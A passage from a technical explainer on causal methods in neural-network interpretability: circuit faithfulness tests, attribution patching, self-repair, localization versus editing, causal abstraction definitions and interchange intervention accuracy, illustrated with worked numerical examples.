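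The resulting circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out a task, contains 26 heads. To test it, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, to 87% of its original value. They call this close match faithfulness, although the test compares only the outputs of the circuit and the full model.

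A high score of this kind was easy to get. A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads described below and the two heads that oppose the answer came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still perform similarly. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the sets of heads most likely to expose a difference, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so components outside the circuit could evidently produce much of the effect.

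The circuit also suggests that the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name. If so, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

### Approximating the effects with gradients

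An exact search needs one run of the network for each component and each prompt. That is affordable for 144 heads but expensive for the neurons of a large model, and hopeless for every combination of them. Mueller and colleagues describe a cheaper alternative, attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. If a component has activation a in the base run and a′ in the source run, and m is the outcome, the estimate is

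indirect effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a,

with the derivative taken at the base. Two forward runs supply the activations, and one backward run supplies the derivatives for every component.

The estimate assumes that the outcome changes linearly between a and a′. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), and the swap changes a from 0 to 3. The real effect is 2, but the derivative at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Improved versions, based on integrated gradients, average the derivative over points between the two activations. In this example, the derivative is 0 over the first third of the interval and 1 over the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct.

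Mueller and colleagues do not count these estimates as causal evidence, because no one has changed the component and observed the result. A researcher can use them to shortlist components and then run the actual swaps on those. The shortlist can still omit components whose derivative happens to be zero.

### Which kind of mediator to choose

The choice of mediator limits what a researcher can find. The table follows the comparison by Mueller and colleagues.

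| Mediator | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or block | The rough region where information passes | How the layer encodes the information, since it holds many features at once |
| Neuron | The effect of a very small unit, for every unit in turn | Concepts spread over many neurons; most neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | Which tokens exchange information | Which of the head's several functions produced the effect |
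| Subspace | A concept spread over many neurons | Concepts the researcher did not think to look for |
| Learned feature | Concepts that no one anticipated | Whatever the learned features fail to reconstruct |

Neurons and heads are parts of the network, so a researcher can list them all. There are infinitely many subspaces, and finding a useful one usually requires labelled data or a hypothesis about the algorithm. The learned features in the last row usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to reconstruct activations from a large set of directions, with only a few active at a time. People can often give such a direction a readable label. But the autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, not to predict what the model does with them, so researchers still have to intervene on the feature to show that the model uses it.

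A wrong guess about the relevant concept can mislead a supervised search. Researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello first looked for a representation of black and white pieces. Later work found that the model represents "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", which swap colours at every turn. Most of these mediators also depend on an assumption of linearity. Some models place the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and a search for single directions can miss this structure.

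Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing the type of component according to the purpose of the study. Layers, neurons or attention heads are enough to locate a behaviour, for instance before editing a model. Subspaces suit tests of a specific algorithm. Researchers who have no hypothesis and plenty of computing power can use learned features.

The early studies of gender bias, agreement, factual recall and IOI relied mainly on GPT-2, whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting sparse features from models with billions of parameters. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers circuit discovery with replacement models, in which researchers substitute sparse, more readable components for parts of the network and trace effects through them. It also covers agents that automate the search, and it treats causal verification as a separate step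 after discovery.

The IOI task is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study what differs inside GPT-2 small when the model fails, as it does on about 20% of that study's prompts. The circuit is now so well known that it complicates the evaluation of automated agents, because an agent that "discovers" it may be repeating published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads but attributes the original paper to the wrong organisation.

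### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their causal tracing results to choose which layer ROME would edit, so ROME's success seemed to confirm causal tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing effects and editing success agree for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and how well ROME could insert a false answer there.

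The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, where the standard methods edit, but edits within those layers still worked.

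One reason for doubt is that ROME left little variance for tracing to explain. It achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, which is nearly the same task as the tracing experiment.

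Tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact during a run, while someone editing the model needs to know where changing the weights would override that information. Hase and colleagues therefore do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any given fact. Tracing also identified the last token of the subject's name as important, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. However, the result undermines the common practice of using a successful edit as evidence that a fact was stored at the edited layer.

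### Components that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They had expected the model to fail, but other heads started to copy the right name. They selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. These heads contribute little to the answer in an intact model.

They suspected that dropout was the cause, since this training technique randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for another prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer.

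To measure compensation, researchers treat the component as the cause. Its direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the correct token. Its total effect is the change in that logit after a researcher replaces the output and lets later components respond. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a component should also disrupt the later ones that rely on it.

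Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text rather than on a special task, and removed single attention heads instead of whole layers. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and in some cases the model did better without the head.

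Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from another component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the rescaling increases what is left by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

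A small total effect therefore does not show that a component did not contribute in the ordinary run. Path patching partly avoids this problem because it holds the other heads at their ordinary values, so they cannot compensate. Wang and colleagues used it to identify the name movers, and found the backup heads only after they removed the name movers.

### Causes that a single swap misses

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such cases follow from how these methods define a cause. Nearly all of them test whether the output would have differed if one component had been different. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when two causes are each sufficient. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, the test counts neither throw as a cause.

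Testing hidden units one at a time can miss the units that carry an effect. For example, a network might have an input X that is 0 or 1, two hidden units M₁ and M₂ that each copy X, and an output Y = M₁ OR M₂, which is 1 if at least one unit is 1. Changing X from 1 to 0 changes Y from 1 to 0, and the two units carry the whole effect. But with X = 1 as the base and X = 0 as the source, replacing either unit alone with its source value leaves Y at 1, because the other unit is still 1.

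M₂ could instead be a backup unit that is 1 only when X is 1 and M₁ is 0, with M₁ = X and Y = M₁ OR M₂ as before. In an ordinary run, M₂ stays at 0 and M₁ alone determines Y.

| Base | Units replaced with their values from the other input | Y, two equal causes | Y, main unit and backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1 | M₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1 | M₂ | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1 | M₁ and M₂ | 0 | 0 |
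| X = 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0 | M₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | M₂ | 1 | 0 |

With X = 0 as the base, each of the two equal causes produces the whole effect alone, so Mueller recommends swapping in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda had also proposed in 2024. Swapping in both directions still misses the backup unit, M₂, because its value is 0 on both inputs and swapping it alone never changes anything. It can be detected only after M₁ has been set to 0 and M₂ is free to respond, as happened with the backup name movers. Holding M₂ at its ordinary value while changing M₁, as path patching does, reveals M₁ in the second network but not in the first.

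Testing groups of components would find all of these causes, but the number of groups doubles with every component added. Mueller suggests using greedy searches, like the one Vig and colleagues used, and more varied prompts, since two components that are interchangeable on one narrow task may differ on another. But if a greedy search starts from X = 1 in the first network, no single swap looks promising, so the search has no basis for selecting either unit.

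How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Backup heads are well documented, but Mueller knew of no case in a large language model where several components are active together and each is fully sufficient for the effect. More often their contributions add up, so each has a measurable effect. Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components for the sake of a fast search, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. Measuring effects on a continuous scale does not solve the problem, because researchers usually still apply a cut-off to decide which components belong in the circuit.

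Mueller's second objection is that A may not affect Y even if A affects B and B affects Y. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The same can happen in a network with B = A + Z and Y = B − A. Raising A by 1 raises B by 1, and raising B alone by 1 raises Y by 1, but raising A leaves Y at Z because A's direct effect on Y cancels its effect through B. Arrows from A to B and from B to Y in a circuit diagram therefore do not establish that A affects the output. They do when all of A's influence on Y passes through B and A can bring about every value of B, but single neurons and heads rarely meet these conditions.

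Keeping only components that change the output can also leave out steps needed to explain the model's behaviour. Earlier work on Pythia-70M, a small language model, had identified a circuit that continues numbered lists. It included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led to that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's own activation as the outcome and found a chain in which early features respond to particular numbers, later ones to lists of numbers, and still later ones to increasing sequences. These steps explain how the model recognises a sequence, but the original search had left them out because their effect on the final answer was too small. Including every such local cause would make the circuit too large to read, so a researcher has to decide how many to keep.

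### What a component computes

Measuring a component's effect accurately doesn't show what the component does. If a neuron at the word "nurse" has a large effect on the pronoun, it might encode gender, or it might distinguish professions from words like "man", a distinction that later layers use to choose a pronoun. Both would produce the same measured effect for this pair of prompts.

Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to justify the names they gave to the heads. Path patching showed that three heads strongly affected the answer, but not that they copy names. To test for copying, they took the activations at name tokens, passed them through the transformation each head applies to what it attends to, and converted the results into token scores. For these heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average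 head.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads that detect repetition pass on which name was repeated or the position where it first occurred. They swapped in activations from source sentences chosen to separate these two explanations, and compared the resulting drop with the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. It was less than 8% as large when the source had a different repeated name in the same position, and at least 88% as large when the source altered the position signal. The heads therefore pass on mainly a position. Wang and colleagues could choose these sources only because they already had both candidate variables in mind, and ranking the heads by indirect effect would not have supplied either one.

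## When an algorithm counts as a description of a network

The two adding networks return the same sums, but only the one with Y = A + C adds the first two digits and then the third. To make this claim precise, we can write the two-step procedure as a small causal model with a variable S for the partial sum:

S = x₁ + x₂, and answer = S + x₃.

Causal abstraction defines when such a model, the algorithm, correctly describes a network. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced the basic version in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* to determine when a detailed model and a coarse one can both be causal models of the same system.

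### Intervening and translating in either order

To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher needs two translations. The function τ converts a state of the network, meaning the values of all its variables, into a state of the algorithm. The function ω converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every allowed intervention i,

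τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network (the low-level model) and H is the algorithm (the high-level model). L_i is the network under intervention i, and Run(L_i) is the list of values its variables then take. On the left side, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right side, the researcher translates the intervention, applies it to the algorithm and runs the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues use this notation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Rubenstein and colleagues state the condition for models with random influences, so in their version the two sides are probability distributions.

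For the network with Y = A + C, τ can take S from A and the answer from Y, and drop B and C. The earlier swap fixed A to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3), and this network returned 12, so τ gives S = 9 and an answer of 12. The translated intervention sets the same input and fixes S to 9, and the algorithm also returns 9 + 3 = 12. With the same translations, the network with Y = B fails the test because its output stays at 6 while the algorithm returns 12.

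Rubenstein and colleagues place two requirements on ω. Every allowed intervention on the high-level model must correspond to at least one on the low-level model, so that it can be carried out. If one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must also extend the other's translation.

This example shows why the second requirement is needed. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ is random, and the high-level model keeps only their sum. Fixing X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and fixing X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. If ω translates these interventions as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", the high-level model predicts both results correctly. But the second intervention was made by adding to the first, while in the high-level model it has to undo the first.

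The equation has to hold only for the allowed interventions, so the choice of interventions is part of the claim. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their examples of exact transformations would fail if they allowed more interventions on the low-level model.

### When a total has no definite effect

Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that changed it. Some trials found that raising the total increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced the disease. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the total's two components, LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on the heart.

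In a simplified version, let risk = LDL − HDL. One diet sets LDL to 4 and HDL to 1, and another sets LDL to 1 and HDL to 4. Both set the total to 5, but the first gives a risk of 3 and the second a risk of −3. Since ω translates both diets as "set the total to 5", the right side of the equation has one value for the risk while the left side has two, whatever formula computes risk from the total. A variable that a researcher proposes for a network can have the same problem. If τ gives two activation patterns the same value but they lead to different outputs, that value has no definite effect on the output.

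Some aggregates can serve as variables in a valid high-level model. Suppose Z₁ = 2W₁ and Z₂ = W₁ + 3W₂, and the high-level model keeps only the average of the two Ws and the average of the two Zs. Setting the Ws to (4, 0) gives Zs of 8 and 4, and setting them to (0, 4) gives 0 and 12. The individual Zs differ, but their average is 6 both times. The average of the Zs is always three times the average of the Ws, because W₁ and W₂ each add three times their own value to the sum of the Zs. Rubenstein and colleagues prove the general result for linear models in which every low-level cause has the same total effect, as long as the allowed interventions set all the Ws or all the Zs together.

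### Matches that come too easily

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that exact transformations are too easy to find. Its first objection is that any two models, such as one of an election and one of a car engine, can be exact transformations of each other. If neither model allows interventions and the external conditions in each are fixed, each model has only one possible outcome. If τ then maps every state of the engine to the actual outcome of the election, the election model is an exact transformation of the engine model, and the same method works in reverse. Beckers and Halpern therefore require a match for every probability distribution over the low-level external conditions, not just a convenient one. They call this stricter relation a uniform transformation.

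Even a uniform transformation can link models with different causal structures. In one model, X₂ copies X₁. In another, X₁ and X₂ have separate external causes and neither affects the other. Suppose the first model allows only interventions that set X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If ω pairs "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", paired interventions always leave the two models in the same state. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ in only one of them.

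The high-level model can also be more detailed than the low-level one. Beckers and Halpern take an arbitrary model and add a switch that affects every other variable. The old equations all hold when the switch is on and change in some arbitrary way when it is off. If τ maps every state of the old model to a state of the enlarged model with the switch on, the enlarged model counts as a uniform transformation of the original, even though nothing in the original corresponds to the off position.

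Their next definition, the τ-abstraction, excludes both cases. The translation τ must reach every state of the high-level model, which rules out the switch. The researcher also no longer chooses ω freely, because τ determines it:

1. Take a low-level intervention and list all the low-level states in which the fixed variables have their new values, whether or not the model's equations allow those states.
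2. Translate each of these states with τ.
3. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, then ω translates the intervention as fixing those variables to those values.
4. If not, the intervention has no translation.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model keeps only the number of votes in favour in each group. Setting all 33 votes in a group, with 20 in favour, corresponds to setting that group's total to 20. Setting a single vote in favour has no counterpart in the high-level model, because it leaves every total from 1 to 33 possible for that group, and no intervention on the totals does that. Similarly, if a group of neurons jointly encodes one variable of an algorithm, swapping just one of those neurons may not correspond to any intervention on the algorithm.

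### A separate group for each variable

In a τ-abstraction, researchers can still leave out interventions that would make the equation fail. A strong abstraction prevents this by requiring that every intervention on the high-level variables have a low-level counterpart, and that the equation hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation.

Beckers and Halpern give two reasonable high-level models that do not meet this standard. One describes an object by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh, while the low-level model uses its mass m, velocity v and height h. If a researcher sets only the mass, any pair of energies is still possible for some velocity and height, so ω maps this to no intervention on the high-level model. But if the object has a velocity of 1 and a height of 1, raising its mass from 1 to 2 doubles both energies. The energies do form a τ-abstraction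 if the allowed interventions always set mass, velocity and height together.

The other model represents a 100 by 100 grid of black and white pixels by the number of black pixels in its upper half and the number in its left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black too. An intervention on the pixels therefore cannot always fix the first count without restricting the second.

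A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable depends only on its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and any remaining low-level variables may go into a leftover group. The energies don't meet this definition because both depend on the mass, and the pixel counts don't meet it because both include the upper left quarter of the grid.

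Beckers and Halpern expected researchers to encounter constructive abstractions most often. They also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor, unspecified technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture does not hold without such conditions.

That paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, and defines an abstraction as a natural transformation. The requirement applies to each mechanism instead of each intervention. Applying a low-level mechanism and then translating its result must give the same value as translating its inputs and then applying the high-level mechanism. Several earlier definitions are special cases of this definition. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*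 (2024) defines abstraction without structural equations. It starts from probabilities and "causal kernels", which specify how interventions change those probabilities, and does not need a separate ω. Avoiding structural equations is less useful for a neural network, whose equations are already available.

### Descriptions that are nearly right

Most scientific models match the systems they describe only approximately. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses a climate model as its main example. Chalupka and colleagues had reduced wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific to one wind variable and one temperature variable. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño, but the small model's predictions were imperfect. Similarly, the ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful.

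Beckers and colleagues measure how far apart the two sides of the equation are. A high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction if the two sides never differ by more than α under any allowed intervention and any external conditions. When α is zero, the model is a τ-abstraction. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two states, and can give more weight to the variables that matter for their purpose.

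In the cholesterol example, suppose the two diets are the only ones available. A model that predicts a risk of 0 whenever the total is 5 has a worst-case error of 3, and no other single prediction does better. But if nine out of ten people who set their total to 5 use the first diet, a model that predicts a risk of 3 is right for those nine and wrong by 6 for the tenth, so its average error is 0.6.

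Beckers and colleagues allow for this with an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. In theory, someone could set a room to 70°F by overheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan almost never does this, so we can ignore the possibility when modeling room temperature.

A small error in the low-level model can become a large one after translation, because distances at the two levels need not be related. For example, if τ records only whether an activation is above zero, an error of 0.02 in the activation can reverse the high-level value.

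In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues generalise the measure by letting the researcher choose how to compare two states, how likely each intervention is, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. In one example, the low-level model adds two whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. Suppose τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 15, the low-level sum is 32, which τ rounds to 30, while the high-level model adds 10 and 10 to get 20. The two results differ by 10 whenever the units digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5.

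Many ways of evaluating explanations are special cases of this measure. Interchange intervention accuracy, for instance, is the proportion of interventions after which the final outputs match. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's predictions near one input, is another. It changes only the inputs, so even a perfect score does not show how the network computes its output.

Causal mediation also fits the causal abstraction framework, with the network abstracted as a chain from input to mediator to output. The chain has no direct arrow from input to output, so it describes the network exactly only if the mediator carries the input's whole effect on the output.

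### A network built to match an algorithm

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. For example, the answer is yes for two circles and two squares, and also for a circle with a star and a square with a triangle. It is no for two circles and a square with a star, because only the circles match. Premack introduced a well-known version in 1983, and psychologists have used it to test abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons and some other species have not succeeded. Some researchers argued that neural networks would not generalise properly on such tasks.

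The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results:

- B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂, and 0 (no) otherwise.

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand for which this algorithm is a constructive abstraction. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

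- First layer: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).
- Second layer: g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄).
- Output: Y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is positive, and their sum is p = |x₁ − x₂|, the size of the difference within the first pair. The other two units do the same for the second pair, and their sum is q = |x₃ − x₄|. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, so the output is

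Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

If both pairs match, p, q and Y are all zero. If only the first pair differs, Y = p − 0.99p = 0.01p, which is positive. If both pairs differ by similar amounts, the subtracted term is larger than |p − q|, so Y is zero. An output of zero therefore means yes, and a positive output means no.

The text of *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the output weights of g₃ and g₄ as +0.99, but the example works only if they are −0.99. With +0.99, p = 2 and q = 3 would give Y = 1 + 4.95 = 5.95, and the network's answer would be no, which is wrong. *Causal Abstraction* has the minus sign in its output formula for a larger version of the network.

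Geiger, Harding and Icard match the algorithm to the network by assigning B₁ to the units h₁ and h₂, B₂ to h₃ and h₄, and C to Y. B₁ is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal, B₂ follows the same rule for h₃ and h₄, and C is 1 if Y is zero. Each input corresponds to itself, and the second hidden layer goes into the leftover group.

An interchange intervention can test this match. Suppose the objects are whole numbers from 1 to 9, rather than the 0s and 1s that the paper's algorithm takes. The base input is (1, 1, 4, 4), in which both pairs match, and the source input is (3, 1, 7, 4), in which neither does. The correct answer for both inputs is yes.

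| Units taken from the source | h | g | Y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| h₁ and h₂ | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 | no | no |
| h₃ and h₄ | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 3 | 3 − 2.97 = 0.03 | no | no |
| All four | 2, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | ReLU(1 − 4.95) = 0 | yes | yes |

In the second row, the network behaves as if the first pair differed and the second matched. It answers no, as the algorithm predicts, although it answers yes to both the base and the source.

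Geiger and colleagues checked the larger version exhaustively. It handles three shapes, each encoded by two input neurons, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. A base can be combined with one source in 6,561 ways, and with two sources, one for each intermediate variable, in 531,441 ways. Code published with the paper confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of these combinations.

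Geiger and colleagues also prove that every match of this kind consists of three operations. The first drops the leftover variables, here the second hidden layer. The second merges each group into one variable, so h₁ and h₂ become one variable whose value is a pair of numbers. The third merges values, so the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 5) both become "different", which discards the size and direction of the difference.

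The algorithm describes the network only for activations that some input can produce. Suppose both pairs in the input match, and a researcher sets h₁ and h₂ to 5, although no input makes both units positive. The two units are equal, so by the rule above B₁ is 1 and the algorithm outputs yes. But p is now 10, so Y = 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 and the network outputs no. Beckers and Halpern required a translation for every low-level state, but Geiger and colleagues let a researcher leave such values untranslated, so that they do not count against the algorithm.

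How well the algorithm matches the network also depends on the range of inputs. If p = 300 and q = 1, then Y = 299 − 297.99 = 1.01, and the network answers no although neither pair matches. It makes this mistake whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. This never happens with inputs from 1 to 9, but if the inputs can be any numbers, the algorithm is only an approximate description. An exact description would have to track the sizes of the differences.

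An exact description of a network isn't obviously better than a simpler, approximate one. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that departs from an algorithm on a single pair of inputs, so strictly speaking it implements a different algorithm with that exception built in. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, and that simpler descriptions may lead to better predictions in general. The simpler algorithm also gives us a standard for calling the network's unusual answer a mistake, whereas the algorithm with the exception counts that answer as correct.

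### Variables that are not groups of neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers found no grouping of the neurons that matched the algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. Such cases require interventions that change only part of a neuron's activation.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) therefore extends the definition to interventionals, operations that take a variable's existing function and return a new one. Suppose a variable would be 472 and a researcher wants to fix only its tens digit to 0. A hard intervention would replace the whole number with a constant. An interventional lets the model compute the number and then changes the one digit, which gives 402. The other digits still respond to their causes, so the researcher can treat each digit as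 a separate variable.

Only some of these operations pick out a variable. Hard interventions follow two rules. The order of interventions on different variables makes no difference, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. Geiger and colleagues accept only sets of interventionals that follow both rules. Fixing digits follows both, but reversing a variable that is 0 or 1 breaks the second, because reversing it twice restores the original value instead of having the same effect as reversing it once.

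These operations let a researcher re-express a model in new variables without losing information. Geiger and colleagues call this a bijective translation. A hard intervention on a new variable corresponds to an interventional on the old ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard use such translations to define implementation: a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system.

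Whether an algorithm counts as a description of a network then depends largely on which translations the researcher permits. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. The circuit computes D₂, the final answer, directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output. D₁ affects nothing, so swapping its value never changes the output.

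This circuit can still be translated into the original algorithm. Let B₁ equal D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₁ and B₂ then have the same values as in the algorithm on every input, and the translation loses no information because D₁ and D₂ can be recovered from them. But setting B₁ to 0 requires both setting D₁ to 0 and giving D₂ a new function, which ignores the first pair and returns 1 only if the second pair does not match. The output changes because the researcher has rewritten D₂, and D₁ still has no effect on it.

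Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether this circuit should count as implementing the algorithm, and they do not settle on one class of permitted translations. Permitting only linear translations would exclude this one, because B₂ is not a linear function of D₁ and D₂. A theorem from 2025 shows that if every translation is permitted, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task.

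## Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Geiger and colleagues could check every possible swap in their hand-built equality network because it had only 81 inputs and they knew which units stood for which variables. A trained network has far more inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which units match which variables. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore turned the definition of abstraction into an experiment.

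1. Propose an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, and write it as a causal model.
2. Match one of the algorithm's intermediate variables to a location in the network.
3. Choose a base and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base with the variable fixed to its source value, and run the network on the base with the matched activation taken from the source.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with other pairs of inputs and other locations.

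The researcher does not need to know in advance what any activation means. In the adding network, the activation at A for the input (4, 5, 6) stands for a partial sum of 9 because the algorithm's partial sum on that input is 9. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the algorithm's variable, the activation cannot be consistently assigned a value, so the match is wrong.

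Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, summarise the result as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s 1[H(b; V ← s) = N(b; L ← s)].

H(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output on the base b with the variable V set to the value it has on the source s. N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on b with the activation at location L taken from s. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. When n is large, researchers estimate the sum from a random sample of pairs.

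### What a score has to beat

In a small example from the same paper, a network computes whether two inputs are both 1:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.

The network gets all four possible inputs right. The proposed algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another and then combines them, and the researchers match these variables to h₁ and h₂. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), swapping h₁ gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". After the same swap, the algorithm has a 1 in both variables and answers "true". Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, and the network and the algorithm agree on 26 of the 32 swaps, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%.

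That is less impressive than it sounds, because 24 of the 32 swaps leave the algorithm's answer for the base unchanged.

| What the researcher tests | IIA on all 32 swaps | IIA on the 8 swaps that should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The network above | 81.25% | 50% |
| A unit with no effect on a correct output | 75% | 0% |
| A network that always answers "false" | 75% | 50% |

Researchers therefore need to compare an IIA with a chance baseline, which depends on the task and on how they choose the pairs. Geiger, Lu and colleagues addressed this by singling out "impactful" pairs, in which the swap changes the algorithm's output.

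IIA also needs to be compared with task accuracy. If every source is the same as its base, IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. A network that often fails the task will disagree with a correct algorithm even without any swaps, so Geiger, Lu and colleagues used only examples that the network labelled correctly. It also helps to run the whole procedure on a network that has random weights or has not learned the task. Such a network does not carry out the algorithm, so a high score must come from the choice of pairs or from the search for a match.

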